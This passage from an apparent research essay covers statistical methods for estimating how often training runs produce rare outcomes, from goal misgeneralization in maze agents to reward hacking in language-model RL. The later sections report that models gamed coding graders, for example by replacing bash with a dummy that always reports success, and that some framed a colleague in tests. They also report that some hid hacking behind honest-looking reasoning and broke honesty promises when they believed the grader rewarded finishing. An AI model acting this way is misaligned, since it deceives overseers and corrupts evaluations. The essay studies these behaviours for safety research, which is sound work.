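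In their mazes, shape usually influenced the agents more than colour, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues reported. The objects were probably easier to tell apart by shape, because each one filled a square of 16 × 16 pixels instead of shrinking to a few pixels. The network was also different, so it is hard to be sure what caused the reversal. Either way, a preference for colour in one maze is poor evidence for a general prior toward colour.

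Brown and Young also tested whether it makes sense to describe these agents as having preferences. They gave each object a score for each agent and used the scores to predict which of two objects the agent would choose more often. The predictions were right for about 90% of the held-out pairs. Training on one feature sometimes changed how much an agent valued another, so the network's variables may not match the ones people name. When they trained agents on one goal and then another, the agents kept some of the value they had learned to place on the first. The order of training affected the agents' choices, but a model that ignored it predicted them almost as well.

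In one of the grid mazes in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025), a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner, so it can learn to go to the corner instead of to the cheese. With standard training, agents learned the wrong goal unless the cheese was away from the corner in about 10% of the training mazes. The reported results are averages over eight seeds per setting, so they don't show whether seeds in the same setting learned different goals.

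Small changes to the training data can also remove the ambiguity between goals. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced goal misgeneralization by placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins spread over only the last fifth of the level learned to find the coin anywhere in it. So the share of seeds that pursue each goal, measured when both goals fit the training data equally well, may change completely when a few training examples distinguish them.

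Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, came closer to counting goals across seeds. They trained agents on a simplified version of the cheese task, with 14 or 15 seeds in each of 12 settings. The grid has only 14,520 possible states, so they could compute each agent's behaviour in every one and measure exactly how far it was from "go to the corner" or "go to the cheese". They didn't have to guess an agent's goal from a few tests, though they still had to choose a cutoff.

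Agents often went through a stage of heading for the corner, collecting the cheese only if it was on the way, before they learned to go straight to the cheese. In some settings no run went through this stage, and in one setting only some seeds did. If the researchers had stopped training early, they would have counted many agents that later learned the intended goal as corner-seekers. The share of seeds with each goal therefore depends on when training stops, as it did for the transformers that learned question formation.

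Elliott and colleagues explain these stages with a version of the posterior for reinforcement learning. For a given kind of behaviour, it depends mainly on

F = n × G + λ × log n

where n is the number of training episodes, G is the regret (how much reward the agent loses compared with the best possible behaviour), and λ measures complexity. The posterior favours the behaviour with the lowest F. A simple behaviour with some regret can therefore win at first, but a more complex one with less regret wins once there is enough data. The switch comes when

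n / log n = (λ₂ − λ₁) / (G₁ − G₂)

where 1 is the simple behaviour and 2 the complex one. Their average estimates of λ were about 126 for the corner stage and 329 for the cheese stage. If heading for the corner cost an agent 0.01 of reward per episode, the posterior would favour it until roughly 250,000 episodes.

In reinforcement learning, then, a goal could be the most common across seeds because it is simple, even though it fits the reward slightly less well than another goal. But Elliott and colleagues say that nobody has yet worked out exactly how this posterior relates to the distribution of agents that training produces across seeds.

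## How many runs it takes to estimate a rare outcome

Ramanauskas and Şimşek found one capable agent with an unusual goal among 512. That is about 0.2%, but the true share of seeds that produce such an agent could plausibly be forty times smaller or five times larger.

### The binomial model

Suppose that each run ends at a given mechanism with probability p, the true seed share, and that the runs are independent. The probability that exactly k of n runs end there is

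P(k) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. A researcher knows k and n and wants limits on p. The usual choice is the Clopper–Pearson interval, which Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, calls by far the most widely used exact interval. "Exact" means that a 95% interval contains the true p at least 95% of the time, whatever p is. The upper limit is the value of p at which a count of k or fewer would have a probability of only 2.5%. The lower limit is the value at which a count of k or more would have a probability of only 2.5%.

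If an outcome appears in one run out of 512, the lower limit on its probability p solves 1 − (1 − p)^512 = 0.025, which gives about 0.005%. The upper limit, computed numerically, is about 1.1%. So the count is compatible with a probability anywhere from one in 20,000 to one in 92.

A smaller experiment of 100 runs would probably have missed the outcome. If the true share is 1/512, the chance that none of the 100 runs shows it is (1 − 1/512)^100, or about 82%. It would take about 1,530 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

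The exact interval is somewhat wider than it needs to be, because a count can only be a whole number and the method has to keep its 95% guarantee for every p. Thulin shows that it is, on average, about 1/n wider than the Jeffreys interval, a common alternative. For one run in 512, the Jeffreys interval is about 0.02% to 0.9%. A difference of 1/n hardly matters for an 80/20 split, but here it is as large as the estimate.

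If k runs produce a rare outcome, the standard error of its estimated frequency is roughly 1/√k of that frequency, regardless of the total number of runs. A relative standard error of 10% therefore requires about 100 such runs. For a mechanism that appears in 0.1% of runs, that means training about 100,000 networks. At 40 minutes each, as for the maze agents, training them all on one GPU would take more than seven years.

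### When no run shows the outcome

If none of n runs ends at the mechanism, the interval starts at zero and only the upper bound matters. The chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is close to 3/n, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. Doctors call this approximation the rule of three.

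| Clean runs | Exact 95% upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 150% |
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 25 | 11% | 12% |
| 100 | 3% | 3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Two clean runs are therefore compatible with a mechanism that most runs learn. Three, the number of seeds in several of the fine-tuning experiments above, only bring the bound down to 63%. (These bounds are one-sided. A two-sided interval puts 2.5% in each tail and gives a bound nearer 3.7/n.)

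The formula also works in reverse, for planning. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, use it to decide how many patients a small safety trial needs. To conclude that a share is below p₀ after seeing only clean runs, a researcher needs

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p₀)

Ruling out a share of 5% or more at 95% confidence takes 59 runs in which the outcome never appears. Carter and Woolson argue that pilot studies can use a looser standard, since a larger trial will follow. At 90% confidence, 45 such runs are enough.

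### Adding a prior over the share

With few runs, a researcher may want to add outside knowledge. The standard way is to describe their beliefs about p before the experiment with a Beta(a, b) distribution, which has mean a/(a + b). After k rare runs out of n, the updated distribution is Beta(a + k, b + n − k). The prior therefore acts like a + b earlier runs, of which a had the outcome. This prior is the researcher's belief about the share of seeds that produce the outcome, not the network's prior over mechanisms.

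For each of three priors, the table gives the value that p has a 95% chance of being below. The first two priors are standard choices for someone who claims to know nothing about p, and the third is for someone who expects a share of about 0.1%.

| Prior | Before any runs | After 5 clean runs | After 100 | After 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), uniform | 95% | 39% | 2.9% | 0.10% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5), Jeffreys | 99% | 31% | 1.9% | 0.06% |
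| Beta(1, 999) | 0.30% | 0.30% | 0.27% | 0.07% |

After five runs, the third researcher's bound is about a hundred times tighter than the others', but it is almost the same as it was before the runs. The mean of the updated distribution is a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed share. With a Beta(a, b) prior and n runs, the prior's weight is (a + b)/(a + b + n). For Beta(1, 999) and five runs, that is 1,000/1,005, or 99.5%, so a reported bound of "below 0.3%" would come almost entirely from the assumed prior.

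Supposedly neutral priors can also mislead. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) point out in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* that these priors put half their probability on values above 50%, which is absurd for most rare events, and that they give different estimates when the count is zero. In their example, a new X-ray contrast agent caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the risk, but a prior built around the old agent's known risk of 0.15% gives a bound of 0.11%.

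They conclude that researchers should use real prior information and say so. That is good advice for a drug with a close predecessor. For seed shares, there is usually much less evidence to support a prior, because changing the depth or weight decay can change a share a lot. I would report the bound from the runs alone next to any bound that uses a prior.

### When the count itself is wrong

All of this assumes that k is right and that the outcome was chosen before anyone looked at the results. Agent-439 doesn't meet the second condition, because it was found by searching 11,264 measurements. If those were independent, there would be a 68% chance that at least one had a value so unusual that it occurs by chance only once in 10,000 measurements.

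Finding no such agent in a second batch of runs, with the outcome to look for chosen in advance, would not settle much. Even if the true share is 1/512, there is a 37% chance that 512 runs would produce none.

A run may also be unusual only on the inputs the researcher happened to use. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten networks per task and, for each network, counted how many of 100 images had a proof that no tiny change to the image could alter the network's answer. On handwritten digits, the standard deviation across networks was 0.057 points for accuracy and 28.9 points for the share of images with a proof. When they split the images into two halves, the correlation between the networks' shares on each half was at least 0.966 for the digits but as low as 0.31 for photographs of the surface of Mars. A network that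 stood out on one half of the Mars images might therefore look ordinary on the other. Retesting an outlier on new inputs takes little compute and should come before estimating how often such runs occur.

Labelling errors distort the estimate more, because their number grows with the number of ordinary runs. Suppose 0.1% of seeds produce a network that recognises stop signs by shape, the rest produce networks that use colour, and the test that sorts them is wrong 1% of the time. Among 10,000 runs there are 10 shape networks, and the test finds practically all of them. It also mislabels about 100 of the 9,990 colour networks. The researcher therefore counts about 110 shape networks, of which only 10 use shape, and reports a share of 1.1%, eleven times the true figure.

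Subtracting the expected errors corrects the estimate only if the researcher knows the error rate very accurately. If they believe it is 0.9% when it is really 1%, the corrected share is 0.2%, double the true share. If they believe it is 1.1%, the corrected share is negative. Training more runs doesn't help, because the number of false labels grows in proportion to the number of runs.

Winkler and colleagues give a medical example of the same arithmetic. A newborn girl was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affects about one baby in 250,000. They estimated the false-positive rate at about one in 14,000, which gave her only about a 5% chance of having the disorder. Using the rule-of-three bound for the false-positive rate instead lowers that chance to 1.8%, which understates the danger even though the bound sounds cautious.

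Rechecking the 110 positives with a second method does help, and it is feasible even though rechecking all 10,000 networks is not. If the second method is also wrong 1% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to those of the first, only about one false label remains. Two behavioural tests could share a flaw that makes their errors related, so the second method should preferably examine the network's internals.

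Correlation between runs also weakens the zero-event bound. If 100 runs fine-tuned from five pretrained models show no events, and the correlation between runs from the same pretrained model is 0.5, they are equivalent to about 9.5 independent runs, and the bound rises from 3% to roughly 27%. If the pretrained model fully determines the outcome, 100 event-free runs from a single model leave the bound at 95%.

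### Changing the recipe and extrapolating back

Because counting a rare outcome takes so many runs, one might instead estimate its frequency by extrapolation. One would change a setting to make the mechanism more common, measure its share of runs at several values where a few hundred runs are enough, fit a curve, and extend the curve to the setting's original value.

Suppose that adding faded stop signs to the training photographs favours the shape mechanism. The share of runs that learn it is 50% with 500 faded signs, 20% with 400 and 6% with 300. A straight line through the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), fits these three points well and gives 0.1% when extended to zero faded signs. A curve based on the normal distribution fits almost equally well but gives 0.005%. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 20, and no practical number of runs at zero faded signs would show which is right.

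The posterior picture gives a reason to prefer the log-odds. If training samples from the posterior, and each faded sign adds the same amount of log-likelihood to the shape mechanism, the log-odds rise in a straight line with the number of signs. But the first assumption is what the seed counts were supposed to test. The line also breaks wherever the recipe crosses a sharp boundary, like the one between clock and pizza networks as attention gets stronger. Measuring a few settings as close to the original as the budget allows gives at least some warning of a bend.

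### Importance weighting

Importance weighting also makes the outcome common, but corrects for the change exactly. One draws samples from an altered distribution q in which the outcome happens often, and multiplies each one by p(x)/q(x), how probable it was under the original distribution relative to the altered one. The average of the weighted samples is then an unbiased estimate of the original probability:

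P(outcome) ≈ (1/n) × Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ)

where h is 1 if the sample shows the outcome and 0 otherwise.

Most recent work on this estimates how often a single trained language model produces a rare output, which is a behaviour rate and not a seed share. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a particular request. They made an unsafe copy of the model by adding a vector to its internal activity that makes it less likely to refuse. To keep the importance weights from varying too much, they blended the copy's predictions with the original's, or let the original take over after the first few words. This needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain counting, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities around one in 10,000. A language model judged which answers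 were harmful, so the labelling problem remains.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, varied the input instead. They estimated how often a random input makes a small model rank a particular token first, for tokens where this happens between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. They got the true values from about 4.3 billion random inputs and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 calls to the model. Their two importance-weighting methods find inputs that favour the target token by using gradients to estimate how changing each input token would affect the target's score.

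Wu and Hilton also tried a method that needs no examples of the rare output. It records the model's final internal state on n random inputs, splits each state into two uncorrelated parts, and combines every first part with every second part to make n² artificial states. This method beat plain sampling but did worse than importance weighting. They still think such methods are worth pursuing, because finding examples can be infeasible. For instance, nobody can find an input that makes a cryptographic hash function produce a chosen output, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the function as random.

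To apply importance weighting to training runs, a researcher would sample the random choices that a seed determines, instead of inputs or words. The probabilities of these choices are known, since starting weights usually come from a Gaussian or uniform distribution and every data order is equally likely. The researcher could draw starting weights from a shifted distribution, train each network as usual, and apply an importance weight to each result.

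In the best case, shifting the distribution of starting weights greatly reduces the number of runs needed. Suppose a run learns the shape mechanism only when its starting weights lie more than 3.09 standard deviations out along one particular direction, which happens in 0.1% of runs. Shifting the distribution 3.09 standard deviations in that direction makes half of the runs learn shape, and about 350 shifted runs estimate the original frequency as precisely as 100,000 ordinary runs.

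But we have to know which direction to shift the weights. Shifting all of them a little doesn't work. In a network with a million weights, moving each by 1% of its standard deviation gives the logarithm of the correction factor a standard deviation of 10, so a typical factor is off by thousands of times and a few runs determine the whole estimate. Following gradients back through an entire training run would take a lot of compute and might not help. In the small grokking networks, changing the number of processor threads flipped the result for 49 of 300 seeds, so the outcome may change too erratically with the starting weights for a gradient to be informative. The n² trick fails because, although the starting weights and the data order are independent, we have to train the network on each pair to learn what it produces.

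A poor choice of q also causes errors that don't show in the samples. If some route to the mechanism is very unlikely under q, the samples will almost never include it, and the estimate will usually be too low. Scherlis and Belrose found an extreme case when they estimated the volume around a trained network by measuring how far the weights could move in random directions before the behaviour changed. Their first estimator was unbiased, but with high probability its result was millions of orders of magnitude too small, because almost all the volume lies in a few directions that random sampling misses. Sampling the flatter directions more often reduced the problem. Their method estimates the volume around a trained network rather than a seed share.

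### Branching from checkpoints

Branching, which statisticians call splitting, dates from the 1950s and leaves the probabilities alone. As *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015) explains, it writes a small probability as a product of larger ones. If every run that ends at mechanism m first passes through stage B₁ and then stage B₂,

P(m) = P(B₁) × P(B₂|B₁) × P(m|B₂)

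For training runs, the algorithm would go like this:

1. Train n networks to an early checkpoint and record the fraction that have reached B₁.
2. Discard the others. Copy the survivors, including the optimiser's internal state, until there are n again, and give each copy a new random data order.
3. Train to the next checkpoint, record the fraction at B₂, and repeat.
4. Multiply the fractions.

If each of the three stages has a probability of 10%, the mechanism's share is 0.1%. Training 100 networks per stage, with stages of equal length, takes as much compute as 100 full runs. At best, the resulting estimate is as precise as one from plain counting over 3,700 runs. It would be less precise in practice because copies of one parent resemble each other.

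The method needs identifiable intermediate states that act as gateways to the rare event, as *Multilevel branching splitting algorithm for estimating rare event probabilities* (2016) describes. Training doesn't always have such states. The transformers that learned question formation all scored 0% on the revealing questions early on, so those scores couldn't have been used to choose which runs to copy. The estimate also leaves out runs that reach the mechanism without passing through the chosen stage.

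Branching also requires that the outcome still depend on chance after the checkpoint. It would suit the lookup-table networks fairly well, since the order of examples decided which solution they found, but every copy of the city models with the worst pretraining would have failed.

### Extrapolating from the most extreme runs

Extreme-value methods use the fact that the largest values in a sample often grow predictably with its size. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, applied this to one model at a time, to forecast failures among many thousands of user requests from a test with only hundreds. For each request they estimated the probability p that the model would show the unwanted behaviour, and converted it to a score:

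ψ = −log(−log p)

In the upper tail, the logarithm of the fraction of requests that score above ψ should be close to a straight line, aψ + b. The line was fitted to the ten highest scores and extended to the point where the fraction equals 1/n, which gives the worst score to expect among n requests.

When 900 test requests were used to forecast outcomes over 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, including tests with only 100 requests, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. One acknowledged weakness is that the method depends on ten data points. It also assumes that later requests come from the same source as the test requests.

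For training runs, each trained network would take the place of a request and would need a score for how strongly it shows the behaviour, not just a yes/no label. This might work for the 100 BERT models, whose scores on the word-overlap traps spread continuously from 5% to 55%. The ten best scores could give a rough forecast of the best score among 10,000 models trained with the same recipe.

Extrapolating from the highest scores would not work where runs fall into separate groups. If 999 networks classify by colour and give every blue octagon almost no chance of being a stop sign, the small differences among their scores reflect how confidently they use colour. Those differences contain no information about how often a run learns shape, so a line through the ten highest scores could badly misestimate that rate, even if it is one in a thousand.

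## Reward hacking and misalignment across reinforcement-learning runs

Maze agents are quick to train and easy to label. It is much harder to count how often training produces the properties that worry people about advanced AI, such as reward-seeking, where a model does whatever it thinks will score well, and scheming, where a model hides misaligned aims during training. Both concern large language models, which take far more compute to train than maze agents, and both can look exactly like honest good work. The closest thing to a seed count for these properties has two runs per model.

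### Two runs per model

A model reward hacks when it gets a high score without doing the task as intended. In a coding task, for example, its program can quit before the tests run, and the grader records a pass. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned such tricks in the company's own training environments also behaved badly in unrelated situations, an effect called emergent misalignment. Nobody outside Anthropic had the models or the environments, so Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026).

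The experiments used two Olmo 3 models, with 7 and 32 billion weights, and OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models, with 20 and 120 billion. Each model was first fine-tuned on about 70,000 invented articles, papers and blog posts that describe three ways to cheat on coding tests. This technique, synthetic document fine-tuning, gives a model knowledge it would otherwise have to get from the prompt. The models were then trained by reinforcement learning on hard programming problems, in an environment where all three ways of cheating worked. Only this last stage was run with two seeds per model, so both runs of a model started from the same weights.

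A configuration mistake produced a second version of the experiment, in which the prompt also described the tricks and asked the model not to use them. The table shows how often the Olmo models framed a colleague in a test that gave them the chance. Their average rate of misbehaviour over six tests is in brackets.

| Model | Documents only | Documents and prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, seed 1 | 65% (12.8%) | 44% (10.1%) |
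| Olmo 7B, seed 2 | 39% (10.0%) | 71% (14.8%) |
| Olmo 32B, seed 1 | 25% (6.3%) | 16% (5.6%) |
| Olmo 32B, seed 2 | 15% (5.7%) | no figure |

All of these percentages are behaviour rates. The 65% is the share of trials in which one trained model framed the colleague, not the share of training runs that produce such a model. To calculate the share of seeds that produce a misaligned model, we have to choose a cutoff. If a model counts as misaligned when it frames the colleague in more than half of its trials, one of the two 7B runs is misaligned in each setting. With a cutoff of 30%, both runs are misaligned in both settings.

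The gap between the two seeds is probably real. If each rate came from about 100 trials, the 26-point gap in the documents-only setting would be nearly four standard errors. The gap is also much larger than the effect of the prompt, since the two 7B runs averaged 52% without the prompt and 57.5% with it. Two seeds are therefore far too few to show whether the prompt made the models worse.

Whether a run learned to hack at all is closer to a yes/no outcome. In the documents-only setting, all four Olmo runs learned to hack and none of the four GPT-OSS runs did. Each GPT-OSS model had only two runs, so the result rules out only the possibility that more than 78% of that model's seeds would learn to hack. In the other setting, where the prompt described the tricks, all four models learned to hack.

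Two details make the rates harder to interpret. Golechha and colleagues tested most models at a checkpoint they picked by hand, just after hacking peaked, and one Olmo 32B run in a prompt-only experiment learned to hack and later stopped. They also trained control models with the tricks disabled, and the 7B control also became slightly more misaligned, so some of the 65% may come from training in general rather than from hacking. Hacking was consistent across their runs, but the wider misalignment varied.

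### Hacking that didn't spread

In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov left out the documents and let the models find the tricks themselves. They trained Kimi K2.5, a large open model, and GPT-OSS 120B on varied coding environments designed so that no single trick would always work. GPT-OSS still found one that did, which was to replace bash, the program that runs the tests, with a dummy that always reports success. It often wrote "let's cheat" before making the replacement.

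Both models cheated more often in environments they had not trained on, including a chess test in which the model can tamper with the game. But their scores on the misalignment tests from the Anthropic experiment stayed at about zero, except on one test that Kimi sometimes failed both before and after training. Yudelson and Ivanov also tried to provoke misalignment by telling the model during training that reward hacking was evil, so that it would learn to do something it associated with being bad. The model's hacking dipped briefly and then returned to its earlier level, and nothing else changed.

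They suggest that the models learned a set of tricks rather than a general character. The invented documents in the earlier experiments may have taught models to treat reward hacking as a single trait, possibly one linked to malice. They also acknowledge that they may have trained too briefly or tried too few seeds. Both models can become broadly misaligned, since fine-tuning them directly on examples of insecure code makes them so.

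Both studies include GPT-OSS 120B, which never learned to hack in the documents-only setting but reliably did in the RL-only one. Its share of hacking runs therefore seems to depend mostly on the training recipe. One likely reason is exploration, meaning how often the model tries unusual things in training. Golechha and colleagues had to increase exploration before even the Olmo models learned to hack from the documents alone.

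### How reward changes the odds

Exploration matters because of the way reinforcement learning works. Suppose a coding model has two strategies, an honest one and a hack, and picks between them at random on each attempt. In a simple version of reinforcement learning, each update multiplies a strategy's weight by a factor that depends on its reward. After t updates, the odds are

(odds of hacking after t updates) = (odds at the start) × exp(η × t × (R_hack − R_honest))

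where R is a strategy's average reward and η is the learning rate. This looks like the formula for posterior odds, with the starting odds as the prior and the accumulated gap in reward as the likelihood ratio. Mallen and Shlegeris compare selection by reward with Bayesian updating in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*.

But these are the odds that a single model hacks on a given attempt, which is a behaviour rate. If every run followed the formula exactly, every seed would end with the same rate, so the share of seeds that mostly hack would be 0% or 100%. The effect of the reward gap also compounds with every update, so a small advantage eventually outweighs any starting odds.

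For example, suppose the model can solve 80% of the problems honestly and hacking always works, so the average reward is 0.8 for honest attempts and 1 for hacking. With η = 0.5, each update multiplies the odds of hacking by e^0.1, or about 1.105. If the model initially hacks on one attempt in a thousand, hacking becomes the more common strategy after about 69 updates.

This rule slows rare strategies less than the one in a toy model by the alignment research group Geodesic. In that model, the push toward a strategy is proportional both to its advantage (how far its reward exceeds the current average) and to how often the model samples it. A rare strategy then grows slowly at first because the model has few examples of it to learn from. The table compares the two rules. The last column gives the chance that the model tries the hack at least once in 100 updates of 64 attempts each, if the hack's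 starting rate doesn't change.

| Starting rate of hacking | Updates until half of attempts are hacks, multiplicative rule | Same, if the push also scales with the rate | Chance of at least one hack in 6,400 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 46 | about 540 | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 69 | about 5,100 | 99.8% |
| 0.01% | 92 | about 50,000 | 47% |
| 0.001% | 115 | about 500,000 | 6% |

A strategy that starts a thousand times rarer takes only two and a half times as long to catch up under the multiplicative rule, but nearly a thousand times as long under the other rule. The same starting model and rewards could therefore give very different results after, say, 1,000 updates.

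The factor in the last column creates the differences between seeds. A strategy that the model never tries gets no reward, so training can't reinforce it. If the starting rate is 0.01% and a single successful hack is enough for the strategy to take over, which is a generous assumption, about 47% of runs would be hacking after 100 updates and 99.8% after 1,000. A researcher who treated the share of hacking seeds after 100 updates as the prior would estimate it at nearly 50%, even though the model initially hacked in only 1 of 10,000 attempts.

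The starting rate matters even more when two strategies earn the same reward. In Geodesic's toy model, the log of the ratio between two equally good strategies changes at the rate

A × (p₁ − p₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are their probabilities and A is the advantage they share. A is positive as long as the model still fails sometimes, so whichever strategy starts out more common keeps gaining on the other. At exactly equal starting probabilities, only the luck of sampling separates them. When Geodesic simulated this with a finite number of attempts per update, runs from identical starting points ended with very different mixtures, and smaller batches and higher learning rates widened the spread. Seeds would split about evenly here, but with a 60/40 start, sampling noise and the pull towards the more common strategy would both affect the split. The seed share would then probably not be 60%.

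Some evidence suggests that a calculation of this kind works for real language models. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a behaviour's starting prevalence and reward advantage together predicted its change during reinforcement learning better than prevalence alone. A related equation for the reward, with one constant fitted on a single run, predicted the gains in each component of the reward across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79. Those runs test the average course of training, but not how much repeated runs of one recipe differ.

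The largest set of repeated runs comes from a toy project, Zhong's *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (2026), which trained a small chat model with 2 billion weights 60 times, letting it grade its own answers to questions about itself. All the runs started from the same weights and used the same prompts in the same order, but the resulting personas were very different. One model claimed human-like feelings, another became a party loyalist, and another praised its own answers as worth full marks. Half of the runs used one wording of the request for a grade and half used another, so there are two sets of 30 runs. The experiment shows how much chance can affect a run's outcome when the reward has no fixed target. It gives no useful seed frequencies, though, because if every run has its own persona, each persona has a frequency of one in 60.

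### Traits that come along with reward

A trait can also spread when the reward has nothing to do with it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use for natural selection. Let s be a score for how strongly an output shows a trait, and let ω be the factor by which one training step changes that output's probability. The change in the average level of the trait is

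ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω × Δs]

The covariance is positive if the step makes outputs with the trait more likely. The second term covers changes in the score of a given output and is zero for any trait that can be judged from the text alone.

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and one training step multiplies the probability of each correct answer by 1.1 and of each wrong one by 0.9. Suppose also that 60% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones have a flattering tone, so 40% of all answers are flattering. After the step, that share rises to 0.55 × 60% + 0.45 × 20% = 42%, although the reward depended only on correctness.

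To test the equation, Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on arithmetic questions with a hint from the user. The reward depended only on whether the answer was right. When the hints were correct at least half the time, the models followed almost every wrong hint in a later test. When the hints were correct 10% or 25% of the time, wrong hints had almost no effect by the end. Averaged over three seeds, the total change calculated from the equation was within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition.

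In this experiment, the share of seeds that learned flattery would probably have jumped from nearly 0% to nearly 100% somewhere between 25% and 50% correct hints. As with the clock and pizza circuits, that share would mostly show which side of a boundary the training recipe is on, and would be little evidence of whether the model leaned towards flattery beforehand.

Under the equation, a trait so rare that no output shows it can't spread, however useful it would be, because its covariance with anything is zero. Soubki and colleagues also point out that the equation accounts for a change between two checkpoints but doesn't forecast the rest of the run, because the covariance itself changes as the model learns.

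### Does varied training favour reward-seeking?

A forecast needs further assumptions about how strategies improve and spread. *Physics of RL*, a post on toy scaling laws for the emergence of reward-seeking, assumes that a model attempts each task either by thinking about what earns reward or by using a local heuristic, a trick that fits one environment. Both strategies can eventually reach a perfect score, and each improves faster the more the model uses it. Reward-seeking becomes the dominant strategy in a single environment if it starts with a large enough lead in skill or improves quickly enough to overtake the heuristic.

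With many environments, practice in one also helps in others. Thinking about the grader is useful everywhere, whereas a trick for one environment may be useless in the next. The main result is that a lower starting probability of reward-seeking can be offset by training on more environments. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line, which means that

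D ≈ c × p^(−k)

where D is the number of environments needed, p is the starting probability, and c and k are constants. If k were 0.5, for example, a model that starts out a hundred times less likely to think about reward would need ten times as many environments before reward-seeking took over.

If real training behaves like this, the prior still matters, but the share of seeds that produce a behavior in a few environments could be wrong for a larger set. For example, reward-seeking might appear in 0 of 100 runs with ten environments and in all 100 runs with a thousand. The toy model assumes that getting better at a task without thinking about reward doesn't help with the reward-seeking approach, which is probably false. A commenter also objected that the model ignores how hard each skill is to learn.

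Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and others, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces trait selection decomposition, a framework for measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The paper tests the framework on several reinforcement-learning pipelines.

The results of Yudelson and Ivanov only partly fit the toy model's prediction that varied training favours reward-seeking. Their environments were more varied than those of Golechha and colleagues, and their models sought reward more often after training. But the models mostly did so in situations similar to the training tasks, and often gave up after trying one exploit. Nearly all of the environments involved software engineering, so the training may not have been varied enough to test the prediction.

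### Labelling a schemer

Counting seeds also requires labelling each run. The usual tests can't show which runs produced schemers, because a schemer that recognises a test should behave as an aligned model would.

In Geodesic's toy model, a model has three ways of thinking: one that fails the task, one that is aligned, and one that is misaligned but just as successful in training. Runs that started with different mixtures of aligned and misaligned thinking had identical success curves throughout training. In a new situation, only the run that began with more aligned thinking did well.

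Reading a model's written reasoning only sometimes helps detect reward hacking. Golechha and colleagues found that penalizing drift from the starting model led some models to hack while writing as if they were solving the problem honestly.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, study how a model's behavior changes when its beliefs change. A reward-seeker and an aligned model behave the same way when the grader rewards what the developer wants, but they should behave differently if they believe the grader rewards the opposite.

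The method uses synthetic documents to create those beliefs. One copy of the model learns, say, that the grader prefers code with double quotes and the developer prefers single quotes. A second copy learns the reverse. Both then do ordinary coding tasks, with no mention of anyone's preferences in the prompt. If R is the fraction of solutions that use double quotes, the measure is

gap = logit R(grader wants double) − logit R(grader wants single), where logit R = ln(R / (1 − R))

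A positive gap means that the model favors the grader over the other party. The documents have to give the two parties conflicting preferences because teaching the model only what the grader likes gave misleading results, since models tended to infer that everyone else liked the same thing.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of GPT-OSS 120B, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which party each copy had been trained to please. Another copy, trained to reward hack, sided with the grader more than the original model did, with an average shift of 86 percentage points compared with 33.

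They then applied it to checkpoints from a single reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one test, the model has promised its supervisor to be honest but can finish the task only by breaking that promise.

| Checkpoint | Breaks the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Breaks the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
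|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. On average across 14 coding tests, the model also sided with the grader more often as the run progressed, while its choices between two other parties, such as users and the developer, changed much less.

These percentages are also behaviour rates. Both checkpoints come from one run, and another seed might have produced a larger or smaller increase. The effect may also depend on the training recipe. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the result on published Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect.

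The method could be used to label many runs, but it would take a lot of compute. For one pair of parties, Højmark and colleagues fine-tune six copies of each checkpoint, two for each of three coding habits, on about 20 million tokens per copy. Labelling 100 runs would take 600 fine-tunings, on top of the reinforcement learning. The scores would also be spread out, like those of the 100 BERT models on the word-overlap traps, so somebody would have to choose a cutoff.

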